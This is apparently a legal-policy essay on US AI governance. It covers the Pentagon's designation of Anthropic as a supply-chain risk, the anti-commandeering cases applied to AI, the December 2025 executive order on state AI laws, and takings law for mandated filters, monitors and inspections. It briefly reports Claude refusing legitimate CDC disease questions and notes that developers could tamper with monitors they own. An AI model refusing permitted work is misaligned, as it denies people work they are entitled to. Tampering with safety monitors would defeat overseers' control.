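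An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Forcing a company to build one might also violate its freedom of speech, though the courts have not settled that question. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

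The Pentagon argues that elected officials, and the commanders they appoint, decide how to fight within the law. Emil Michael, a senior official, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a ban. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier that controls lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Anthropic replied that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. It accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

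The Pentagon had a strong case for choosing another supplier, since a commander can't reasonably wait for a company's permission during an operation, but a much weaker case for punishing Anthropic's other business. Losing the military contract, worth up to $200 million, would have left the company roughly where it was before it won the contract. The ban on unrelated dealings with contractors would have left it far worse off than that, which is a sign that the condition was really a command.

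A power to compel AI companies for the sake of national security can be used to remove safeguards as well as add them. A congressional ban on orders that weaken safeguards would go too far, because safeguards sometimes block legitimate government work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had good reason to ask about disease, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. A better rule would require officials to explain in writing why they need a safeguard removed and let the company challenge the order before complying.

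### Two courts on the same dispute

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process beforehand. She also ruled that Hegseth had misused the statute at issue in her court, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". She wrote that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose these wider penalties.

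On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to refuse tasks as manipulation, even without a bad motive. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it doesn't bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole.

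The judges also emphasised different facts. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The D.C. majority worried about limits that Anthropic might train into a model before delivery. Both can be true, because a company that cannot access a deployed model still decides how to train the next one. But the department tests each new model before using it, and those tests should reveal broad refusals even if they miss rare ones.

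Their disagreement about free speech is harder to reconcile. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The department had worked with Anthropic for years while the company advocated for safety, and acted only when negotiations failed. This is good evidence that the refusal started the dispute, but weaker evidence that speech played no part in the response, because Michael's memo justifying the designation listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

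Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority doubted that the label had done much more harm than an ordinary contract termination would, since Anthropic's reported value had risen above $900 billion. But Anthropic has many other customers. A small developer that sold mainly to defence contractors could lose most of its business, so it would have little practical freedom to refuse.

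On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government replied that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

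If the ruling stands, it could conflict with safety mandates. According to the National Law Review's analysis, the Pentagon could treat an ordinary software supplier as a risk merely because it can cut off a customer's access. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to have that ability. A developer could lose its defence work for having a feature that Congress required. Congress could prevent this by specifying that a safeguard required by federal law is not, by itself, a supply chain risk.

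## Federal compulsion of states

Congress can order a developer to test its model for knowledge of nerve agents, but it cannot order California to do the testing. The Supreme Court developed this rule against commandeering mainly in cases about radioactive waste, handguns and sports betting. The rule limits how far the federal government can enlist states in AI safety, and it affects the current campaign to stop states from making their own AI laws.

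### An order to take radioactive waste

In 1979 only three sites in the United States accepted low-level radioactive waste, which includes medical fluids and power-plant workers' protective gear. The site in South Carolina took about three-quarters of it. That year the sites in Nevada and Washington closed temporarily after transport and packaging problems, and South Carolina's governor halved the amount his state would accept. The states negotiated a compromise through the National Governors' Association, and Congress enacted it in 1985. Under the compromise, the three states would keep taking other states' waste for seven more years while the others arranged to dispose of their own.

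*New York v. United States* (1992) describes three ways the law pressed states to meet its deadlines. States with disposal sites could add a surcharge to waste from other states, and the Energy Secretary put part of the surcharge into a fund for states that met the deadlines. States with sites could also charge more for waste from a state that fell behind, and eventually refuse it. Finally, a state that still had no solution by 1996 had to take ownership of the waste if its producer asked, and pay for any damage the producer suffered from delay.

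The Court unanimously upheld the payments and the limits on access. The payments were an ordinary condition on federal money. If a state lost access, the burden fell on the hospitals and power plants that produced the waste, and the state government remained free to do nothing.

The Court voted six to three to strike down the order to take ownership. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that Congress could not transfer private waste to a state, because that would force the state to subsidize the waste's producers, and that Congress could not order a state to regulate either. A choice between two unlawful orders was therefore "no choice at all". A state that ignored the payments only went without the money, but a state that did not regulate would have ended up owning the waste.

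Justice Byron White thought the majority had misread the history. The states had written the deal and asked Congress to make it binding. New York had supported it and kept sending its waste to other states during the extra years it allowed, while asking the courts to cancel the penalty for not building a site. White argued that New York should have to keep its side of the deal.

O'Connor replied that the Constitution divides power between governments to protect individuals, so state officials cannot waive that protection. She added that officials may have selfish reasons to accept a command. Few voters want a waste site nearby, so a member of Congress would rather let the state choose the site, and a governor would rather say that Congress left no choice.

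Her answer means that Congress could not order every state to set up an AI inspectorate, even if all fifty governors asked it to. The states could instead make a binding agreement among themselves, with Congress's consent. Justice John Paul Stevens, who also dissented, thought that states that had joined regional waste agreements were still bound by the terms they had accepted.

### From sheriffs to sports betting

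Five years later the Court extended the rule from legislatures to individual officials. The Brady Act of 1993 required background checks on handgun buyers. A national checking system was due by November 1998, and until then local police chiefs and sheriffs had to make a reasonable effort to check each buyer within five business days. Two sheriffs, from Montana and Arizona, sued, and in *Printz v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1997) ruled for them five to four.

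The government argued that Congress had made the policy and the sheriffs were only carrying it out. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that sheriffs still had to make policy, since they had to decide whether to take officers off felony investigations to do the background checks. If sheriffs had no policy to make, he thought, that would be worse for the states, because Congress would be treating them as puppets. He also refused to weigh the burden on sheriffs against the benefits of the checks.

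Stevens, dissenting again, thought the benefits of the checks deserved more respect. They had stopped about 6,600 sales a month between 1994 and 1996, and more than 70% of the rejected buyers were convicted or indicted felons. He also argued that an epidemic or a terrorist threat might require local officials to act before federal staff could arrive, and he found nothing in the Tenth Amendment that stopped Congress from enlisting those officials.

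*Murphy* concerned a 1992 federal law that barred most states from authorising sports betting but did not make sports betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey's voters later chose to allow it, and in 2014 the legislature repealed part of the state's own ban. The sports leagues sued, arguing that Congress had not commandeered the state because it had told New Jersey only what it must not do.

In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that Congress may forbid a state to pass a law even though it may not order the state to pass one. Justice Samuel Alito called the distinction "empty" because Congress would control how state legislators vote either way. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent mainly concerned how much of the federal betting law should survive. She would have kept its separate ban on private betting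 businesses that operate under state law, because that ban regulated people and companies directly.

### Liberty, blame and cost

Alito gave three reasons for the rule. The first was that liberty is safer when two governments can check each other. Scalia had been more concrete in a passage of *Printz v. United States* (1997) reproduced by Teaching American History, where he warned that federal power would grow immeasurably if Washington could use the police of all fifty states for free. If a federal official wanted to close down chatbots whose politics he disliked, for example, states could refuse to lend their police and inspectors, and he would have to rely on federal staff.

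On accountability, Alito argued that voters should know whom to blame. If Congress ordered Illinois to inspect frontier models and an inspection delayed a popular release, angry users would probably complain to Illinois rather than to Congress.

He also argued that Congress should face the costs of its own programmes. Annual tests of 30 models would cost about $60 million a year. Members of Congress would have to decide whether the tests were worth that much if Congress paid for them, but if they could order states to do the work, they could take credit for AI safety without raising the money.

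The argument from cost is the most concrete, but it can't explain the whole rule. Ordering New Jersey to keep an old ban would have cost the state little. Accountability explains that case better, because the state's legislators would have taken the blame for a ban their voters had chosen to end. Scalia also wrote that states would take the blame for a federal programme's defects even if they didn't have to pay for it. So the federal government can't make a command to a state constitutional by paying for it, although the Fifth Amendment often lets it take private property if it pays.

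White raised the serious objection that a rule meant to protect states could leave them with less influence. If Congress can't make states carry out a federal plan, it has more reason to displace them and regulate alone. For example, instead of requiring inspections and letting Illinois design its own, Congress could give the whole job to a federal agency.

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires every member country to designate authorities to supervise AI systems, and the European Commission can take a country that fails to do so to the EU's Court of Justice. In a separate dissent in *Printz*, Justice Stephen Breyer pointed to the EU, Germany and Switzerland, where he said people often see local enforcement as a protection for local government because it keeps the central bureaucracy small. This is a good reason to doubt that commandeering always threatens liberty. However, EU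 governments vote on EU laws through the Council, while American state governments have no vote in Congress.

### Ways to get states to cooperate

Congress can let a state choose whether to run a federal programme, and have federal officials run it if the state declines. The Supreme Court approved this in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). Congress had set standards for surface coal mines and let each state either enforce them or leave the job to federal officials. A state that declined did not have to spend anything. The federal workplace safety and clean water laws use the same method.

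*FERC v. Mississippi* (1982) went slightly further. Congress had required state utility commissions to consider certain federal standards, but not to adopt them. The Court upheld this partly because Congress could have taken over the field completely, and a state could avoid the requirement by no longer regulating utilities. In *Murphy*, Alito described the requirement as modest and noted that the case came before the Court developed the commandeering rule.

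Congress can also attach conditions to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld some highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Under the tests summarised in the opinion (Justia), the spending must serve the general welfare, and the condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the money, and not violate any other part of the Constitution.

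The Court also considered whether the pressure on South Dakota was too great. The state stood to lose 5% of its highway funds, less than half of 1% of its budget. *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned Congress's expansion of Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. A state that refused to take part could lose all its existing Medicaid money, which made up more than 10% of an average state's budget. Seven justices found the threat coercive, and Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head". The government could withhold the expansion money from states that refused, but not their existing Medicaid funds.

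For a state that spends $50 billion a year, the threat in *Dole* would put less than $250 million at risk, and the threat in *Sebelius* more than $5 billion. The Court did not say where between those figures pressure becomes compulsion. Size may not be the only test, because the Court was also troubled that Congress had used money for an established programme to force states into what Roberts considered a new one.

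Congress can regulate a state that does the same things as a private business. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld a law restricting the release of personal information from driver's licence records, which states had been selling. The law bound both the states and the private companies that resold the information. The Court upheld it because it regulated states as owners of data and did not tell them how to govern their citizens.

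### What Congress could ask of states on AI

These cases do not protect AI companies from federal orders. For states, the answer depends on what Congress wants them to do.

| What Congress wants | Can it give the order? | Lawful alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A state agency inspects frontier developers | No | Pay states that agree, or let them choose between inspecting and leaving the work to federal staff |
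| A state repeals its AI safety law | No | Displace the law by regulating developers or giving them a federal right |
| A state hospital keeps logs of its AI system | Yes, if private hospitals must do so too | Attach the duty to health funding |
| A state office forwards the incident reports it receives | Unsettled | Require developers to report to a federal agency directly |

The *Hodel* method would suit inspections well. Congress could set the standard for a weapons test and let Illinois supervise it, with federal inspectors taking over if Illinois declined. The offer is credible only if those inspectors exist, but a few dozen frontier models would need far fewer inspectors than thousands of mines or factories. Congress could also sign contracts with willing states, as O'Connor suggested in *Printz* for continuing the handgun checks.

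Federal law can treat the state hospital like any other operator. Justia's *Supremacy Clause Versus the Tenth Amendment* describes a Supreme Court decision that applied federal labour law to state schools and hospitals because their working conditions affect interstate trade. The Court reversed itself in 1976, then returned to its original position in 1985. Congress could therefore require all hospitals, public or private, to log each drug dose that an AI recommends. It could also give public schools that use the chemistry tutor the same duties as private ones.

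A rule for something only governments do would be legally riskier. Suppose Congress required human review whenever a state agency used AI to decide who qualifies for welfare. No private company makes that decision for itself, so the state could argue that Congress was directing how it governs. In *Reno*, the Court left open whether a federal rule for states must also cover private parties. Congress could avoid the problem by making the review a condition of the federal money that helps pay for the benefits.

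It is less clear whether Congress can make states hand over incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services will hold reports of serious failures that federal officials may want to see. O'Connor noted that *Printz* had not decided whether Congress can require purely administrative reports, and gave the example of a law that makes police forces report missing children to the Justice Department. Scalia's majority opinion counts somewhat against such a duty, because one of his objections was that sheriffs had to hand over information that belonged to the state. Congress has little need to resolve the question, because it can require developers to send the same reports to the federal government.

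If a dangerous model were running on rented servers in Nevada, Congress could not order state police to seize them, even if the police were an hour closer than federal agents. The police would probably help if asked, as they do in most disasters. But because Scalia declined to weigh benefits, a state could lawfully refuse however great the danger. Congress would be wiser to pay for agreements with state police before an emergency than to rely on the Court to make an exception.

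### Could Congress simply ban state AI laws?

A federal law might bar states for ten years from enforcing any law that regulates AI models, and set no federal rules in their place. Its wording would resemble that of the betting law in *Murphy*, because it tells states what they may not do, but Alito warned against judging such a clause by its wording. He considered the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 valid, though it also provides that no state "shall enact or enforce" laws on airline prices and routes.

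Alito required a preemption clause to rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and to be best read as regulating private actors. The Airline Act met the second requirement because it gave airlines a federal right to set prices free of state control. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* similarly distinguishes regulating private actors from commanding state governments.

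One way to apply this is to imagine a company defending itself in court. If Texas sued an airline over its fares, the airline could reply that federal law let it set them. A casino could not make a similar defense under the betting law, because that provision gave casinos no federal right to take bets. Only the state could violate the provision, so a casino that took bets did not break it either.

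Under the ten-year ban, a developer sued by California for failing to publish a safety framework could reply that federal law let it operate without one, which resembles the airline's defence. Opponents of a ban can answer that Alito described the airlines' right as subject to certain federal constraints, while a ban alone would leave developers with almost none. But he did not say that a federal right must come with federal duties, and the law that gave airlines this right also lifted most federal controls on their prices.

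A court would therefore probably uphold a federal ban on state AI rules if it covered only rules for private companies, especially if Congress wrote it as a right to develop and offer AI systems. Breyer remarked in *Murphy* that New Jersey would have gained little from its victory if the rest of the betting law had survived, because the only flaw was in Congress's method. A ban that also stopped a state from deciding how its own police may use AI would be much harder to defend, since that part would give no private company a right to do anything. Congress might defend that part as a rule that treats all users of AI alike, but only if the ban also stopped private companies from limiting their own use of AI, which would make little sense.

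### The executive order of December 2025

Congress had not passed such a ban when President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump objected to fifty different sets of rules and singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he wrote might force models to give false results. The order instructs only federal officials, so it does not commandeer anyone by itself. The legal question is whether those officials have the powers it directs them to use.

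The Justice Department's task force can argue in court that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is otherwise unlawful. The commerce argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law on how farmers must house pigs to sell pork in the state, even though nearly all the farmers were elsewhere. California's AI laws also apply to companies elsewhere that serve Californians, although a developer could argue that it can't easily build a separate model for one state.

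The order also required the Commerce Department to publish, within 90 days, a list of "onerous" state laws that conflict with the president's policy. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel unconstitutional disclosures. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois rely heavily on disclosure, so they were obvious candidates.

Two other agencies received instructions that could affect those laws. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Under *Murphy*, the commission would need authority from Congress to override them, and it is not obvious that a regulator of telephones and broadcasting has such authority over AI developers' safety reports.

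The Federal Trade Commission had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices displaces state laws that change a model's truthful outputs. Its July 2026 proposal came about four months late and relies on a real conflict between state and federal duties. Alito gave an example of such a conflict from a case about generic drugs, in which federal law barred manufacturers from changing a label that state law effectively required them to change. An AI company will often be able to obey both laws. If Colorado required a lender to adjust its model to avoid discrimination, the lender could make the adjustment and tell customers about it, which would deceive nobody.

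### Broadband money as pressure

Trump's order also uses federal grants. The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, which Congress created in 2021, has a budget of $42.45 billion for high-speed internet, according to TechInformed. The order told the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for the programme's "non-deployment" funds, broadly the money left for purposes other than building networks. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says the department will withhold this money, but the order applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

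A state would probably struggle to show that the pressure is coercive. If a state with a $50 billion budget stood to lose $400 million, the loss would be 0.8% of its budget, even if it would have received the whole sum in one year. That share is much closer to the one in *Dole* than to the one in *Sebelius*. The order also does not affect the money for building networks, which is the programme's main purpose.

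A better argument for the states is that Congress did not set the condition. In *Dole*, Congress itself had told the Transportation Secretary to withhold highway money. It attached no condition about AI laws to the broadband programme, and states had spent years planning around the programme's terms before Trump signed the order. The Senate considered tying broadband money to a pause in enforcing state AI laws, but dropped the pause in July 2025. To impose a similar condition, the department would have to find that power in the existing statute.

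The condition must also relate to the purpose of the money. The order tries to establish this link by requiring the department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects and the applications that depend on fast networks. The link may be plausible for a law that makes an online service unavailable in a state. It is much less plausible for California's SB 53, since requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework has no obvious effect on the cost of bringing internet access to a farm.

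The order's instruction on other grants could put more money at stake. Every federal agency must consider making its discretionary grants conditional on a state having no conflicting AI law. A state that already has one could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it receives the money. Under *Murphy*, Congress cannot order states to do this, but under the spending cases the government may be able to pay them to agree. The condition would be hard to defend if the grant paid for something unrelated to AI, such as flood defences. Ten agencies that each threatened 1% of a state's budget could together threaten as large a share as in *Sebelius*, and a court would have to decide whether to add the threats up.

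EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws* predicted in March 2026 that the affected states would challenge any enforcement in federal court. A state would have its strongest case after the department refused it a specific sum because of a specific law. But the threat can influence legislators considering a new AI law long before that, because they can't know whether a court would restore the money.

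The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a law that would displace conflicting state rules. Their proposal had to exempt lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own purchase and use of AI. Exempting states' own use avoids what would be the hardest part of a ban to defend under *Murphy*. The exemptions apply only to the proposed law, and do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law such as California's SB 243, or the Commerce Department from listing it as onerous.

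### Preemption in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act would impose duties on developers, so a clause displacing state rules on the same risks should easily satisfy *Murphy*. Representative Trahan and industry disagree about how much state law it should displace.

Trahan's plan to displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one would save developers little work. A company that obeys the federal rule will usually also satisfy a weaker state rule on the same subject, so displacing the state rule mostly spares the company a duplicate report. The company would still have to follow every stricter state rule.

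The text would also need to define "less strict". Suppose the federal law required developers to report all serious incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents but only 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. If courts compared the rules one at a time, California would lose its 15-day deadline and keep its 24-hour one. If they compared whole laws, they might decide California's was weaker overall and displace the 24-hour deadline as well. Comparing individual rules would follow Trahan's purpose more closely, but developers would need lawyers to work out which parts of each state law survived.

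Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and the company has said it will rewrite that wording. The revision could matter most in Illinois, whose yearly outside audits go beyond what California and New York require. If Congress adopted a clause that overrode every state rule on catastrophic risk, Illinois could lose its audits before the first one takes place in 2028.

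## When a required safety measure takes property

Congress can give a developer orders that it cannot give a state, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay if an order takes the developer's property. The Fourteenth Amendment applies the same requirement to states and cities. Most safety rules cost companies money, and courts rarely treat that cost as a taking. They are much more likely to find a taking when a government occupies a company's property, seizes it or gives outsiders a right to enter it.

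The Supreme Court explained why the government must pay for property it takes in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). Suppliers had provided materials for Navy boats that a Maine shipbuilder failed to finish, and state law gave them a claim on the hulls until they were paid. The federal government took over the hulls, which made those claims worthless, and the Court held that it owed the suppliers compensation. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Fifth Amendment keeps government "from forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that, in fairness, the whole public should bear.

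That principle is hard to apply to AI safety. Everyone benefits if no chatbot explains how to make nerve agents, which suggests that taxpayers should pay for the filter. But the danger comes from the developer's own product, which suggests that the developer should pay. Judges usually decide such cases with narrower tests.

### How courts recognise a taking

Jean Loretto bought a five-storey apartment building in Manhattan in 1971 and later found a cable television company's equipment on the roof, including about 36 feet of cable half an inch thick. New York law required landlords to accept such equipment for a fee that a state commission normally set at $1. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held six to three that a permanent physical occupation is always a taking, no matter how small the space or how useful the equipment. Justice Thurgood Marshall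 reasoned that the owner can no longer possess or control the occupied space, or get any money by selling it. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, criticizing the Court for basing a rigid rule on a dispute over one-eighth of a cubic foot of roof space.

The U.S. Supreme Court was equally strict about goods in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To steady the raisin market, a federal programme required growers to hand over part of their crop without charge, 47% in one season and 30% in the next. When the Horne family refused, the government fined them about $480,000, the value of the missing raisins, and added a penalty of just over $200,000. The Court held that the government must pay when it takes a car or a crop, just as when it takes a house. The government objected that it could have limited how many raisins farmers sold, with the same effect on their income, and the Hornes agreed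 that such a limit would not automatically be a taking. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that the means matter under the Constitution as well as the result.

*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended this strict treatment to a right of entry. California let union organisers visit farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Six justices held that the state had taken the growers' right to keep people out, and that the limited hours affected only how much compensation it owed. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the state had regulated that right, not taken it, and warned that the ruling could make many ordinary rules complicated or impractical.

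Roberts answered with three exceptions. An isolated trespass is not a taking. The government also takes nothing if it relies on a long-standing limit on ownership, such as its power to search lawfully. And it can require access as a condition of a licence or permit, if that condition passes the nexus and proportionality tests from the building-permit cases. Legal Planet's *The Illusions of Takings Law* (2021) argues that owners may lose more than they gained from the case. Once a court finds a long-standing limit on ownership, it no longer has to ask whether a restriction is reasonable, and far more owners face restrictions than invasions.

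A rule can also be a taking if it leaves land with no economic use. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina in 1986, and two years later a state law stopped him from building houses on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state must pay for such a loss unless its existing law of property or nuisance already ruled out what the owner wanted to do. A nuisance is, roughly, a use of property that unreasonably harms neighbours or the public. Justice Antonin Scalia gave the example of a nuclear plant found to be on an earthquake fault. The state could order its owner to remove it without paying, because running a reactor there was never lawful.

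Scalia treated goods differently from land. He wrote that because governments have long controlled commerce closely, people who own goods for sale should know that a new rule might make those goods worthless. His example was a federal ban on selling eagle feathers.

Most other restrictions fall under the test in *Penn Central Transportation Company v. City of New York* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to put a 50-storey office building on top of it, and the city's landmarks commission refused. The Supreme Court considered three factors:

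- how much the restriction costs the owner
- how far it upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner invested
- the character of the government's action, since an invasion looks more like a taking than a programme that spreads benefits and burdens widely

The company lost, partly because it could go on using the terminal as it always had. Justice William Rehnquist dissented, asking whether all the city's taxpayers or only the owners should bear the cost of preserving landmarks. This is the same question as in *Armstrong*. Owners usually lose under the three factors.

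### Gates, sprinklers and smoke detectors

Courts have long let governments require safety equipment without paying for it. In the 1890s Chicago extended a street across the tracks of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, and a jury awarded the company $1 for the public's right to cross. The company argued that the jury should have considered the cost of gates, a tower to operate them, planking and flagmen. In 1897 the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the city had to pay for the right of way it had taken but not for the company's cost of obeying safety rules.

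The Court gave two reasons. The first was that the railway had accepted its charter, a special grant from the state, on the understanding that the state would regulate it for safety. This reason fits AI companies poorly because they have no such charter. The second was that everyone holds property subject to the state's power to stop it from needlessly endangering people, which applies to a chatbot as much as to a railway.

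The sprinkler case involved a much heavier cost. In 1940 a company built a four-storey lodging house on the Bowery in New York, in full compliance with the law. In 1944 the state ordered lodging houses that were not fireproof to install automatic sprinklers. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that a fire in an old lodging house had killed many people. The owner said that sprinklers would cost about $7,500, or 30% of the building's value of about $25,000, and that the building was largely fireproof and had an alarm and a constant watchman.

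In *Queenside Hills Realty Co. v. Saxl* (1946), the Court ruled against the owner without ordering a trial on these issues. Justice William Douglas wrote that experts may disagree about fire hazards, and that a legislature may choose the most cautious course that engineering offers. He also wrote that obeying the old rules does not make an owner immune from new ones. A developer that built its model to comply with the law in 2026 would therefore still have to follow a stricter rule in 2028.

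The case is weaker authority on takings because the owner argued only due process and equal protection. Marshall still cited it in *Loretto* as an example of the housing rules that states may impose without paying for every loss. He added that the *Loretto* ruling did not affect rules requiring landlords to provide mailboxes, smoke detectors or fire extinguishers, which fall under the three-factor test.

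A smoke detector takes up about as much room as the boxes on Loretto's roof, so Blackmun found the distinction between the two unconvincing. Marshall answered that the landlord owns the detector. An owner chooses the model, decides where to put it and can move it to repair the ceiling. Loretto could not move the cable without the company's cooperation, and she complained that the installers had damaged her building and left it ugly. Ownership matters even more for a server, because whoever controls a device inside a developer's network may be able to read the network's traffic or let an attacker in.

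A safety order must be related to safety. In *Toledo, Wabash & Western Railway Co. v. City of Jacksonville* (1873), a dispute about posting a flagman at a single-track crossing, the Illinois Supreme Court wrote that a legislature may not use safety as a pretext for burdensome orders that protect nobody. A developer could use that argument against an order to install a filter that plainly didn't work, but it would be asking the court to cancel the order, not to award compensation for a taking.

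### A filter, a monitor and an inspector

Suppose Congress orders the developer of the chemistry tutor's model to build a nerve-agent filter and run it at a cost of $2 million a year. The developer writes the filter, owns it and runs it on servers it controls, so no outsider occupies its property. A court would therefore apply the three factors from *Penn Central*. If the developer has $500 million in annual revenue, the filter costs 0.4% of that. Investors have known for years that governments were planning AI safety rules, and a duty that binds every frontier developer is ordinary regulation. The developer would almost certainly lose. A small operator whose filter cost more than its annual profit would have a better argument, but the lodging house case shows that courts will tolerate high costs.

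The result changes if a federal agency bolts its own sealed device into a server rack to record how much computing each training run uses. If the device stays indefinitely, it is hard to distinguish from Loretto's cable boxes, and the government would probably have to pay. The claim would belong to whoever owns the rack, often a cloud provider. The payment could be tiny, perhaps little more than $2,000 a year if that is what the space would rent for. The developer would worry more that the device might reveal its trade secrets, which would raise a separate legal claim.

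An agency could require the company to install government software instead of hardware. *Loretto* concerned a solid object on a building, and Marshall called the holding very narrow. After *Cedar Point*, the Center for Progressive Reform said that unrequested emails might be called an invasion of a computer, and courts have not settled how far that idea goes. A company could cite a 1946 case in which military planes flew so low over a farm that the Court found a taking, though they never touched the ground. But those flights made the land much less useful, whereas a small monitoring program might use a thousandth of a server's capacity. A court would probably apply the three factors, and the company would probably lose unless the program badly slowed its work.

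Congress could avoid taking property by requiring each developer to own and run a monitor that meets a published specification, much like a required smoke detector. But a developer can tamper more easily with a monitor it owns, and $2,000 a year is a small price for one it can't alter. In this case the government may do better to accept that it is taking property and pay compensation.

The rule in *Cedar Point* applies to inspections, but its exceptions cover most of what an AI safety agency would want to do. An inspection under a valid warrant is not a taking, because owners never had a right to shut out lawful searches. An agency can also make inspections a condition of a licence or registration. Chief Justice Roberts listed pesticide makers, drug companies and nuclear sites among the businesses that the government already inspects under such conditions.

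A developer might answer that selling software is not a favour from the government. In *Horne*, the government argued that farmers who disliked giving up raisins could sell their grapes for wine. Roberts replied that selling produce is not a special benefit for which farmers must give up their rights, and he distinguished raisins from hazardous pesticides, which a company needs permission to sell. A frontier model that might help someone make a chemical weapon resembles the pesticides, while an ordinary homework assistant is closer to the raisins. A law that required every chatbot company to accept inspections as a condition of doing business would therefore be easier to challenge than one limited to models that pose such risks.

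The legally riskiest version would station private evaluators permanently in a developer's offices, an idea that Governor Newsom has asked experts to consider. Like the union organisers, the evaluators would be outsiders with a standing right to enter. But they would be there because of a risk to the public, and Roberts noted that the organisers' access was unrelated to any such risk. If the right to enter were a condition of a licence and covered only the rooms and hours needed for testing, a court would probably uphold it without requiring compensation.

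### Computing power and company shares

Suppose the government requires each large developer to give a federal laboratory a tenth of its computing power for safety research. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing would give up $100 million worth. This would probably be a taking, because the government would be using the company's machines for its own work, much as it demanded part of the growers' raisin crop in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*. The government would have to pay compensation even though the company kept the other 90%.

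The comparison is not perfect, because the developer would still own the computers and would lose only computing time. But in a wartime case, the Court found a taking when the federal government temporarily took control of a coal mine and directed its operation to prevent a national miners' strike, even though the company still owned the mine. A developer that rents its machines from a cloud provider could claim compensation for the use it had paid for.

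Congress could instead order developers to use a tenth of their computing to test their own models. The cost would be the same, but developers would choose the tests and run them for their own products, so a court would probably treat the order as regulation. A cap on the computing used to train any one model would also be regulation. As with the raisins, the government can often impose an equal cost without paying compensation if it lets owners keep their property.

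In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the federal government take half the stock of the major AI producers. He argued that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, so humanity should share the wealth. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, the law professor Ilya Somin responds that stock is private property and that confiscating half of it is plainly a taking. He reasons that if putting a cable box on part of a roof requires compensation, taking half a company does too.

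Sanders calls the transfer a one-time 50% tax, and governments don't compensate people for taxes. Somin replies that calling it a tax doesn't settle the matter, because the plan would give the government control of the companies. Otherwise a government could seize a house and call it a tax payable in land. He is probably right about a transfer of voting shares. A cash tax that raised as much money would be harder to attack on this ground, because the government would not acquire the companies. With compensation, the plan would be lawful, but half of a company worth $900 billion would cost $450 billion.

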